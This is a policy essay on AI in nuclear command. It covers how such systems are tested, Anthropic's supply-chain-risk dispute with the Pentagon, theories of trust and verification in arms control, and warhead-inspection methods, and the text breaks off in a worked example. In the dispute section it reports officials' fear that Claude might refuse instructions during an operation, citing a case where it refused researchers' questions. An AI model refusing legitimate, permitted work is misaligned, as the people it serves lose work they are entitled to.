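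Outsiders do not agree on whether nuclear command contains any AI to test. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop said AI was already in parts of it, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Seven months later, Shanahan, a retired general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. They may simply be using the term differently, because the workshop report describes current American use as "classic" AI, which follows written rules, and says the US is probably still exploring machine learning. But if Shanahan and the workshop's specialists can differ on this, outside evaluators have little chance of designing the right test.

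### What developers and officials miss

People inside the system may also lack the knowledge to design a good test. Several speakers at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026 described a translation problem between policymakers and AI developers. Participants said that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules for them, while developers often know too little about nuclear operations and crisis decisions to foresee how their systems might behave there.

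When secrecy limits testing, people can miss problems. A developer might count a correct answer as a success even though it arrived too late for the warning crew to use. An official might approve a language model after one good demonstration, unaware that rewording the question slightly could have changed the answer.

The same participants described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. They also described the models as so sensitive to context that a buyer can learn little from a general certificate. The Federation of American Scientists accordingly advises Congress and the executive branch not to assume that general AI assurance methods will carry over to nuclear uses, where AI will probably have to be much more reliable. It proposes separate tests for each use, covering false alarms, deliberate manipulation, cybersecurity and "model drift",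 the decline in performance as conditions move away from those in the training data.

The organisation also wants evaluators to test the people and the AI together in realistic conditions. This is surely right, because a model with a mediocre false-alarm rate could be tolerable if officers catch most of its mistakes, while a much better model could be dangerous if they stop checking. But such tests need real officers, and no crew has time to take part in 30,000 exercises.

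American officials may have no agreed standard to test against. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no US guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in NC3, or for comparing it with alternatives such as a change of doctrine. The workshop was unclassified, so secret guidance could have existed. Both reports from the Federation of American Scientists are based on expert opinion rather than experiments, and the organisation says that individual participants do not necessarily endorse its policy options.

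### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Private developers know how they trained their models, but they can lose the ability to observe them once a government installs them on a classified network. In late 2024, Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by the data company Palantir and cleared for information up to "secret". Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, this was the first large language model operating inside classified systems. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, which he runs, had also been the first frontier developer to deploy its models at the national laboratories. He listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the military and intelligence uses.

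By then Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Neither objection was specifically about nuclear weapons. On 4 March 2026 the company received a letter designating it a supply chain risk, which allows the department to exclude its products from military contracts. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said he did not believe the action was legally sound and that the company would challenge it in court.

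The government's case was about who controls a military system. MeriTalk reported that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Officials also feared that people could die if the model refused instructions during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a possible operation that Anthropic had said its terms of use would not allow.

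Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's reply that it could not interfere, because it cannot see a deployed model, has no technical means of controlling it and has no "kill switch". The company also argued that the Pentagon can test models before using them. In October, seventeen former national security officials supported the company. They argued that the designation was politically motivated, and warned that developers will hesitate to set safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted.

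The courts have split over the designations of Anthropic. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that a designation under one statute was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under another statute by two to one. The majority did not question Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

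Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The court still upheld the designation, finding it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now Anthropic can still work with other parts of the government, presumably including NNSA, which belongs to the Department of Energy, but not Strategic Command.

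Anthropic and the Pentagon each have a valid concern about what they cannot check, whoever is right on the law. If Anthropic cannot see how its models are used in classified work, it will learn of failures there only if the government reports them, and it cannot check whether customers follow its terms. The Pentagon can test Claude before deployment, as Anthropic says, but it cannot tell from the model's weights what Claude will refuse to do. If Claude refused one legitimate request in 10,000, testers would find that as hard to detect as a rare false alarm. They would also have to guess which requests might arise in a future war.

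### Cleared reviewers

Officials can reasonably reply that they can test the AI themselves. Cleared reviewers can open the archive, use real sensor recordings and watch the crews at work. They can see how the systems are actually connected, which university researchers are unlikely to be shown. They can also act on a fault without revealing it to the enemy. An honest internal team may be all a government needs to answer questions such as whether a maintenance model predicts failures better than the old schedule.

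Testing by cleared reviewers is less convincing for rarer and more serious failures, because a clearance only gives access to existing data and there have been few nuclear crises. The pool of cleared AI specialists is also small. Reviewers who work for the office that bought a system may be reluctant to fail it, and may have the same blind spots as its builders. Shanahan, who knows the military side well, wants experts from technology companies and universities to support official studies of AI in and around nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists suggests new ways for operators, evaluators, developers and the national laboratories to work together securely, including joint "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

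Giving a few outsiders security clearance for a particular review seems a sensible compromise. The laboratories could also test each other's models, provided each wrote its own tests. Neither step would help foreign governments or the public judge the results, but both would reduce the chance that everyone involved had made the same mistake.

A national fail-safe review is a broader internal check, in which a government searches its own nuclear forces and command systems for ways a weapon might be used by accident, without authority or because of false information. Reviewers could ask whether exercise data can still reach a live warning model, whether two supposedly separate warnings depend on the same software, and whether a crew can switch the AI off and keep working without it. They could also look for AI in the conventional systems that feed nuclear command, which worries Shanahan as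 much as AI in NC3 itself.

Reviews of this kind work well for finding particular faults. One documented path from a training tape to a live alarm is enough to justify a repair, even without statistical evidence. The reviews are much weaker evidence that no other faults exist, and they go out of date when someone retrains a model or connects it to a new data source. A government could repeat the review after every major change, but it would have to decide in advance what counts as major.

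Governments could publish a summary saying that a review took place and that they have corrected the faults it found. This would be a confidence-building measure rather than verification, but it might persuade a rival to carry out its own review.

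## Do rules need trust or verification first?

A rival that reads such a summary has to decide whether to believe it. It may trust the other government, meaning it expects that government to return cooperation rather than exploit it. Or it may have evidence that the review took place and that engineers repaired the faults. Trust is a belief about intentions, and verification gives a state confidence about conduct. A state can have one without the other. The US does not worry much about how many warheads Britain has, although Britain no longer publishes the number. During the Cold War, the US could count Soviet missile silos quite well but hardly trusted Moscow.

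The order matters for AI because either requirement could delay rules. Trust could take decades to build, and most of the methods needed for verification do not exist yet.

### How rivals come to trust each other

Talk is a poor way to build trust because a hostile state can make the same promises as a friendly one. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that rivals can instead use costly signals, which are steps that a state with bad intentions would be reluctant to take. His central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. He applies this to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

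Some invented numbers show why the cost matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy. The rival then announces that people will always control its nuclear weapons. If trustworthy and untrustworthy states are equally likely to announce this, the estimate should stay at 30 per cent. Now suppose the rival scraps a useful weapon, which 80 per cent of trustworthy states would do but only 20 per cent of untrustworthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

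(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

The estimate changes because one kind of state would make the sacrifice more often than the other (80 versus 20). If both would make it equally often, the other side would learn nothing from it, however painful it was.

*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* describes laboratory experiments that tested Kydd's model and strongly supported the direction of the effects he predicted. These results are encouraging, although no laboratory can reproduce the stakes of a nuclear rivalry.

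AI makes costly signals harder to send. Satellites can photograph the pieces of a destroyed missile, but outsiders don't see a state delete a model from its command system, and someone may have kept a copy. The deletion would need some verification before it could build any trust.

*Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a tension between building long-term trust and getting cooperation now. If a state rewards every concession, even a hostile rival has a reason to make some, so the state learns less from them about what the rival wants. Good verification probably has the same side effect. When inspectors would almost certainly catch a cheat, a state's good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave without them, so verification can replace trust for years without building much of it.

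### Why states refuse inspection

A government that cannot read its rival's intentions might prefer to rely on inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to this because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A team that checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how best to attack the base. Without this problem, two rivals should usually be able to find an agreement that leaves them equally secure for less money than an arms race. People often blame the fear of secret cheating, but that fear is not a sufficient explanation, because a state could dispel it by opening its bases and factories until the other side was satisfied.

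An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring exposes cheating often enough to deter it. The security requirement is that monitoring does not give the inspecting state so large an advantage that it would do better to attack or build more weapons than to comply.

Coe and Vaynman put this into a formal model in which one state may secretly try to arm and the other watches. An agreement can survive the temptation to cheat only if

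δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ in any one period. W is what the cheating state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, and V is what it would get if the agreement collapsed and the other side punished it. The left side is what the cheating state stands to lose. S is the total benefit the agreement creates for the two states, and the bracket is the probability that the cheating comes to light, either because the attempt succeeds (λ) or because monitoring exposes it first (τ, if the attempt has not yet succeeded). The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 because these consequences come later.

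Coe and Vaynman count success in arming as exposure because they assume that a newly armed state will reveal its strength to get better terms. That assumption is reasonable for a missile but more doubtful for AI in nuclear command, since a government that had secretly automated part of its launch procedure might prefer not to reveal it. Exposure would then depend on monitoring alone, and the monitoring would have to be better.

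Surprisingly, the two states in the model could always reach an agreement if monitoring revealed compliance and nothing else, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would see its rival's new weapons at once and respond as quickly as it ever could. Cheating would therefore only start the arms race the two states would have had anyway, so neither would lose anything by trying an agreement. This is the best theoretical argument for developing inspection methods that protect secrets, though it assumes that both governments want to save the money and would respond to a violation.

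Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The US was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The Iraqi office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not examine the programmes without learning about his security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the US invaded in 2003. A government that refuses to show how AI supports its command system may likewise be hiding a forbidden use, or only where its leaders would shelter.

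A state may also want to conceal weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", in the words of the minister who ran the navy. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers were able to limit battleships in the 1920s and 1930s without inspectors because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. A state with a mediocre AI warning system might oppose inspections for the same reason Britain did, and it would have nothing as visible as a battleship to limit instead.

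Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. The figure shows that their cases matter, but it does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. They chose the cases to cover a wide range of periods and weapons, and every case also involved other obstacles.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a state gains 4 by breaking an agreement if nobody finds out, and loses 6 if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability p, its expected gain is

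4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p.

Cheating stops being worthwhile once p reaches 0.4.

Let t be the access that inspectors get, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything they ask for). Even with full access they would catch only half of all violations, so the chance of detection is 0.5t. The inspected state loses 5t from the secrets they learn, and it will accept a loss of no more than 3. It will therefore allow access only up to t = 0.6, where the chance of detection is only 0.3. The two states cannot agree, even if both sincerely want to.

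Now suppose engineers find a way to protect the secrets, so that the same access costs only 2t.

| Access (t) | Chance of detection | Loss without protection | Loss with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |

An agreement works when t is 0.8 or higher. Inspectors get more access than before because the inspected side has less to lose by granting it, though they are no better at finding violations.

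Better intelligence could have the same result without any protection. If access stays at 0.6, the inspectors miss 70 per cent of violations. Spies and satellites would need to catch only one in seven of those to raise the total chance of detection to 0.4. This is why Coe and Vaynman emphasise sensors that a state can use without its rival's help. They also suggest a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state is complying. But Iraq's experience gives states reason to suspect that a rival's spies would get into such a body too.

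Enforcement matters as much as access. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Suppose that, in the example, a state caught cheating is penalised only half the time and otherwise keeps its gain. The chance of detection then has to be at least 0.8 to deter cheating. Even full access gives only 0.5, so no amount of protection for secrets could make the agreement an effective deterrent.

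### Technologies that inspectors can tell apart

Two numbers in the example, the 0.5 for detection and the 5 for lost secrets, depend heavily on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined the distinguishability and integration of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which affects how much inspection an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely a state uses it, the more unrelated secrets inspectors are likely to come across.

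Long-range missiles became a good subject for arms control because they are easy to distinguish from civilian technology and have few uses. Civilian nuclear technology is hard to tell from a weapons programme, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But it is fairly isolated from everything else, so states could let in IAEA inspectors without exposing their armies' secrets. Arms control is hardest when a technology is both hard to distinguish and used everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". Their examples are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since about 1970.

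The US and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree limits on anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans said the Shuttle was harmless but struggled to find a way to prove it. An inspection might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about its other space systems.

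Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, with "insurmountable challenges" for control, and Herbert Lin also considers limits on AI unverifiable. This pessimism is plausible for AI as a whole, but Vaynman and Volpe's evidence does not test it directly. They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as communications equipment, and most military AI is of that sort. They explain that states have had little reason to limit such technologies, so the lack of past agreements on them does not prove that inspection was the obstacle.

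AI in nuclear weapon programmes is also a narrower subject than AI in general. A model that does one job on an isolated computer in a warhead laboratory has fewer connections to the rest of the economy than a commercial chatbot, even if the two began as the same product. Countries also differ in how closely they integrate nuclear and conventional systems. The American command system has many conventional uses, so an inspector would see much that is unrelated to nuclear weapons. India's and Pakistan's systems might expose fewer unrelated secrets, but whatever they did expose could matter more because their arsenals are small.

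A technology can also move out of the dead zone. The superpowers failed to agree a freeze on missiles in 1964, but in the 1970s they limited long-range missiles without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the rockets themselves mattered more. By the late 1960s, military missiles were going into hardened silos while space rockets stayed on large open launch sites, so analysts could tell them apart. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments might deliberately make AI for nuclear command easier to distinguish from other AI, for example by agreeing to keep it on separate, specially built machines. Inspectors would still need a way to check what ran on those machines.

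Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on behaviour where control of a technology looks hopeless, since other states can often see the effects of an action. They acknowledge that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Responding late may be acceptable for a rule against cyber attacks on warning systems, but it is poorly suited to a rule on automatic launch, where the first visible violation could be a nuclear strike.

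### Three agreements from the end of the Cold War

Some of the deepest nuclear cuts ever made had no verification. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced sweeping changes to American nuclear forces, including the withdrawal of many tactical weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. He challenged the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev responded on 5 October. In January 1992, Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, went further. An article by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons under these Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, reports that the whole American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

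Moscow and America's closest allies learned of the plan only hours before Bush announced it, and he made none of it conditional on a Soviet response except the proposals for talks and a formal treaty. Koch's earlier study of the same name, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2012), describes how crews taxied their bombers away from the alert areas the next morning. By the end of that day, the US had no bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years. Koch worked on arms control in Bush's White House, so she is well informed but hardly a neutral judge of the policy.

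The initiatives show that nuclear restraint does not always need verification, but the conditions were unusual. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and the thousands of small warheads spread among its forces had become a danger to Moscow and everyone else, so neither government had much to gain by secretly keeping them all. American and Soviet inspectors were already visiting each other's missile sites under an earlier treaty, which must have made the promises easier to believe. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises Vaynman's more general argument that uncertainty about a country's domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. There was a lot of such uncertainty in the autumn of 1991.

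NTI points out that the lack of verification also makes it difficult for outsiders to establish whether the two countries complied, whether they could reverse the cuts and whether they intend to keep to them. Nobody outside the Russian government knows how many tactical warheads Russia kept.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the standard example of the danger of relying on promises. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a network of apparently civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and foreign governments that suspected the truth had no right to send inspectors. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

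Unilateral restraint failed too. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and the Soviet programme grew anyway. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the US, said he had believed the Americans were cheating as well. If many of his colleagues thought so, inspections of American laboratories might have removed one of their reasons for carrying on.

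The case shows that a major power can break an unverified ban on a huge scale for almost two decades, but it is much weaker evidence that inspectors would have prevented this. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the dead zone, and the convention is the only agreement they found there. A laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons, and a country may have thousands of laboratories. AI resembles biology more than missiles in this respect, which is a problem for proposals to copy missile treaties.

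The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had some of the most intrusive inspections the superpowers ever accepted. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the US demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors into American factories. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

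When talks resumed in 1985, the negotiators found a less intrusive form of access. Inspectors would watch one missile factory closely, using a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The treaty also allowed radiation measurements for a similar purpose. Coe and Vaynman report that the Politburo also came to see the military's objections as reflecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence more than a need to protect Soviet power. Part of the apparent conflict between transparency and security had come from the military's habit of secrecy and its wish to hide embarrassing facts.

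It is hard to say whether trust or verification came first here. Gorbachev was trying to reassure the West, and a leader who expected war might have judged the same inspections differently. But the treaty did not require either side to take the other's word, and both destroyed all the missiles they had declared.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, after a phase-out the two governments had agreed in advance. Ending them limited how much each government could learn about the other's forces, and both then relied on their own intelligence. In 2014 the US publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The US withdrew in 2019, and the treaty collapsed.

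The treaty's collapse is weak evidence against inspections, since they had stopped long before the dispute. American intelligence noticed the missile, but that did not bring Russia back into compliance. Inspectors with a right to examine the missile might have produced evidence that other countries could accept, if Russia had let them near it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* still credits the treaty with making competition between East and West more stable and predictable while it lasted.

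### Where governments could start

The need for verification depends on how much a state could gain by breaking a rule. In the invented example, the chance of detection must be at least the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If the gain falls from 4 to 1, this minimum drops from 0.4 to about 0.14. Inspectors would then need access of only about 0.29, and the inspected state would lose about 1.4 in secrets even without protection. If the state has nothing to gain, it has no reason to cheat and verification is unnecessary.

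Some possible rules on AI are close to this last case. A government that skips safety tests on its own warning model mainly endangers itself, though it also endangers the country it might mistakenly attack. A ban on using AI to find enemy submarines would be different, because a state that secretly broke it could gain a large military advantage.

Unilateral restraint suits rules of the first kind. A government could require officers to confirm any AI warning by a separate method because it fears its own mistakes, and the rule would be worth having whatever its rivals did. The government would need no treaty and could act within weeks, as Bush did. But a rival may not believe the policy is real, and the next government can reverse it in secret. The National Institute for Public Policy would add that a hostile state will not limit something it considers essential to its goals, and the Soviet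 biological programme supports that view. A government should therefore be wary of giving up anything it would need if its rival cheated.

A second approach is to begin with confidence-building measures. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the AI talks Washington and Beijing agreed on in September should be judged as a confidence-building measure. It cites the hotline that the US and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Americans used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Such cooperation expanded over time to include an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972 and permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987.

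These measures work best against accidents that neither side wants, because both then have good reason to tell the truth. They are much less useful against deliberate cheating. A hostile state gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline, so on Kydd's theory its rival should not trust it much more for doing so. The measures also may not last. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. But even a broken arrangement can be useful, because when a state suddenly stops behaving as others expect, that may be an early warning of trouble.

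Supporters of putting verification first can point to the best record of upholding serious limits. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the systems states have used to verify nuclear agreements. The strongest, including those for the INF Treaty and the later treaties on long-range missiles, had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems did worse, as the IAEA's failure in Iraq before 1991 showed.

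This record calls for caution because undetected violations would not appear in it and because governments tend to accept strong inspections where inspection is easiest. Baker's optimism about AI also concerns training large models on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle find and count. A small warning model running on one computer inside a command bunker would be much harder to inspect. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the first hurdle is whether the two sides are seriously open to an agreement. If they are not, even the best verification method will go unused.

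Governments can put verification first without waiting for a complete system. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before they did for the more important long-range missiles. Baker recommends that governments likewise start with a limited system for AI that they can expand quickly if they later want to, and meanwhile develop ways to inspect hardware without exposing the data on it. They can start that research while relations are bad, and each can do much of it alone. If they wait until relations improve, they may not have time to finish. The political opening of 1991, for example, lasted only a few months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

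## How can an inspector confirm a warhead without learning its design?

Arms control specialists have spent decades looking for ways to inspect an object without seeing it, and most of this work concerns warheads. Suppose a state promises to dismantle 100 warheads and presents 100 sealed containers. Inspectors who look inside may learn how to build a warhead or defend against one, but if they cannot look, the state could fill some containers with scrap and keep the weapons. A government trying to prove which AI model runs in its warning centre would face a similar dilemma. Research on warheads is more advanced, because physicists have already built and tested equipment for inspecting them.

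Specialists call the state that owns the item the host, and the party that examines it the inspector.

### Checks under past treaties

Treaties have mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers instead of warheads. According to Princeton University, inspectors counted those but did not check whether countries dismantled the warheads. The INF Treaty let each side remove and keep a missile's nuclear device before destroying the rest of the missile.

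New START, the treaty between the US and Russia that expired in February 2026, also limited the number of warheads on deployed missiles. Inspectors chose a missile, the host covered the objects at the missile's front end, and the inspectors counted them. The host didn't have to prove that the objects were real warheads, because each one counted towards its limit and a fake would only have used up part of its allowance. If the host said an object was not a warhead, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. A reading no higher than the natural background was good evidence that the host was right, and it revealed nothing secret.

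Dismantlement reverses this incentive. A host that gets credit for every warhead it destroys gains by presenting fakes, so inspectors need evidence that the object is real. A real warhead gives off radiation, but detailed measurements of that radiation are secret.

For buildings, the usual compromise is managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the IAEA's stronger inspection rules both allow. The host may cover equipment, switch off computer screens, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random rather than see them all. In return, it must make a reasonable effort to answer their questions another way. Managed access works well for secrets that an inspector might notice in passing, but it is much less useful when the inspector needs to check the secret object itself.

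Inspections under the INF Treaty came closest to measuring a warhead. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union moved into some former SS-20 bases. Both missiles travelled in canisters, and some of their parts were so alike that American inspectors could not rely on appearance to tell them apart. But an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons that pass through the canister wall, so the inspectors counted neutrons at agreed points and checked whether the pattern fitted one warhead or three.

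The instrument's crudeness helped, because a simple neutron counter records how many neutrons arrive but reveals little about their source. In 1989, American and Soviet scientists tried a much better instrument, a gamma-ray detector, on a cruise missile aboard a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. Its readings identified materials inside the warhead. Inspectors would like that much detail, but the host wants to keep all of it secret.

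### Information barriers

An information barrier hides the detailed measurement from the inspector. A computer analyses the detector's readings and shows the inspector only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

The computer can use one of two tests to determine whether an item passes. An attribute test checks for a few properties that both sides agree a warhead should have, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template test compares the item with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine.

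Checking attributes is simpler than comparing a warhead with a template because nobody has to supply a reference warhead. But Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the thresholds are set, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. A state could fill a container with the right amount of plutonium in a shape that would never explode. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) observe in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* that the properties being checked may also be secret. A template check is much harder to fool because the fake has to resemble a real warhead in everything the detector measures.

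Even a green light can reveal too much if inspectors can choose a new threshold for each measurement. For mass, seven answers are enough to narrow the value to less than 1 per cent of the original range, since 2⁷ is 128. The "negative guidance" that American officials reportedly gave French weapon designers had the same weakness. An agreement therefore has to fix the thresholds before any measurement.

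The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, took the attribute approach. The US, Russia and the IAEA worked out how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in a secret form. According to Glaser and colleagues, the system confirmed only that plutonium was present, that its mass was above a minimum, and that its mix of isotopes (versions of an element with different atomic weights) was within agreed limits. The three parties developed equipment and a draft legal agreement but never put the system into use.

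Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could help to verify dismantlement. Giving Norway design information would have broken the NPT, so Britain had to keep it secret even though the two countries are allies. In a 2009 exercise, they swapped roles. Norwegians played the host, with a mock weapon that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, and British experts played the inspectors. In 2010, Norwegians inspected a British site under managed access. The two countries also built an information barrier together.

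These exercises suggest that non-nuclear states can take a useful part in inspections without learning how to make a bomb. They are weaker evidence about inspections between rivals, because neither country had anything to gain by cheating and both wanted the project to work.

Rivals would have to trust the same box. The host must make sure that it does not leak secrets (certification), and the inspector must make sure that its green light reflects a real measurement (authentication). Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes how an inspector could abuse the electronics to steal sensitive data, and how a host could abuse them to make a harmless object look like a warhead.

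Each side's precautions make the other's job harder. The host will probably want to keep the box between inspections, which gives it time to tamper. After a measurement the box may contain secret data, so the host has good reason not to let the inspector open it. Building several identical boxes helps, since the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and take another home to examine. But this cannot rule out a hidden function that both boxes share. Vavrek and colleagues think it may never be possible to prove satisfactorily that a box has no such function, especially if it relies on software.

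### The zero-knowledge protocol

The nuclear verification specialist Glaser, the computer scientist Barak and the physicist Goldston proposed a way to inspect a warhead without recording its secret design. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces an inspector that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

An example with marbles shows how this can work. Alice has two small bags and wants to convince Bob that both contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. Each pair gets its own large random number of marbles, the same in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same number. Bob doesn't learn that number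 because he never saw what was in the last two buckets beforehand. If Alice had made one pair unequal to hide a difference between the bags, she would succeed only if Bob left that pair until last, a 1 in 10 chance.

To apply this to warheads, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, replaced the buckets with bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets. A fast neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays in place. The detector has no electronics to hack, and bubbles can be added to it before the inspection.

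The three published the protocol in *Nature* in 2014. A beam of neutrons passes through the item, and an array of detectors behind it records how many get through at each point. This would normally produce a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. To prevent that, both sides agree in advance on a total count for every detector. The host then secretly exposes each detector to neutrons, so that it starts with that total minus the count expected from a genuine warhead. For a genuine warhead, the measurement should bring every detector to the same total, so the inspector sees a blank picture.

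The inspector needs some protection against dishonest preloads, so the host prepares two sets of detectors. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under inspection.

Glaser and Goldston (2015) report in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that the simulations for the 2014 paper used a total of 5,000 counts. Neutrons arrive at random, so the totals vary. They follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average. For an average of 5,000, the standard deviation is about 71, so roughly two thirds of totals should fall between 4,929 and 5,071.

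As a made-up example, suppose a genuine warhead adds 2,000 counts at one detector and a fake adds 2,300. The correct preload for the genuine warhead would be 3,000 counts, while a preload made to suit the fake would be 2,700.

| Item behind the beam | Total with honest preload (3,000) | Total with false preload (2,700) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead (adds 2,000) | 5,000 | 4,700 |
| Fake (adds 2,300) | 5,300 | 5,000 |

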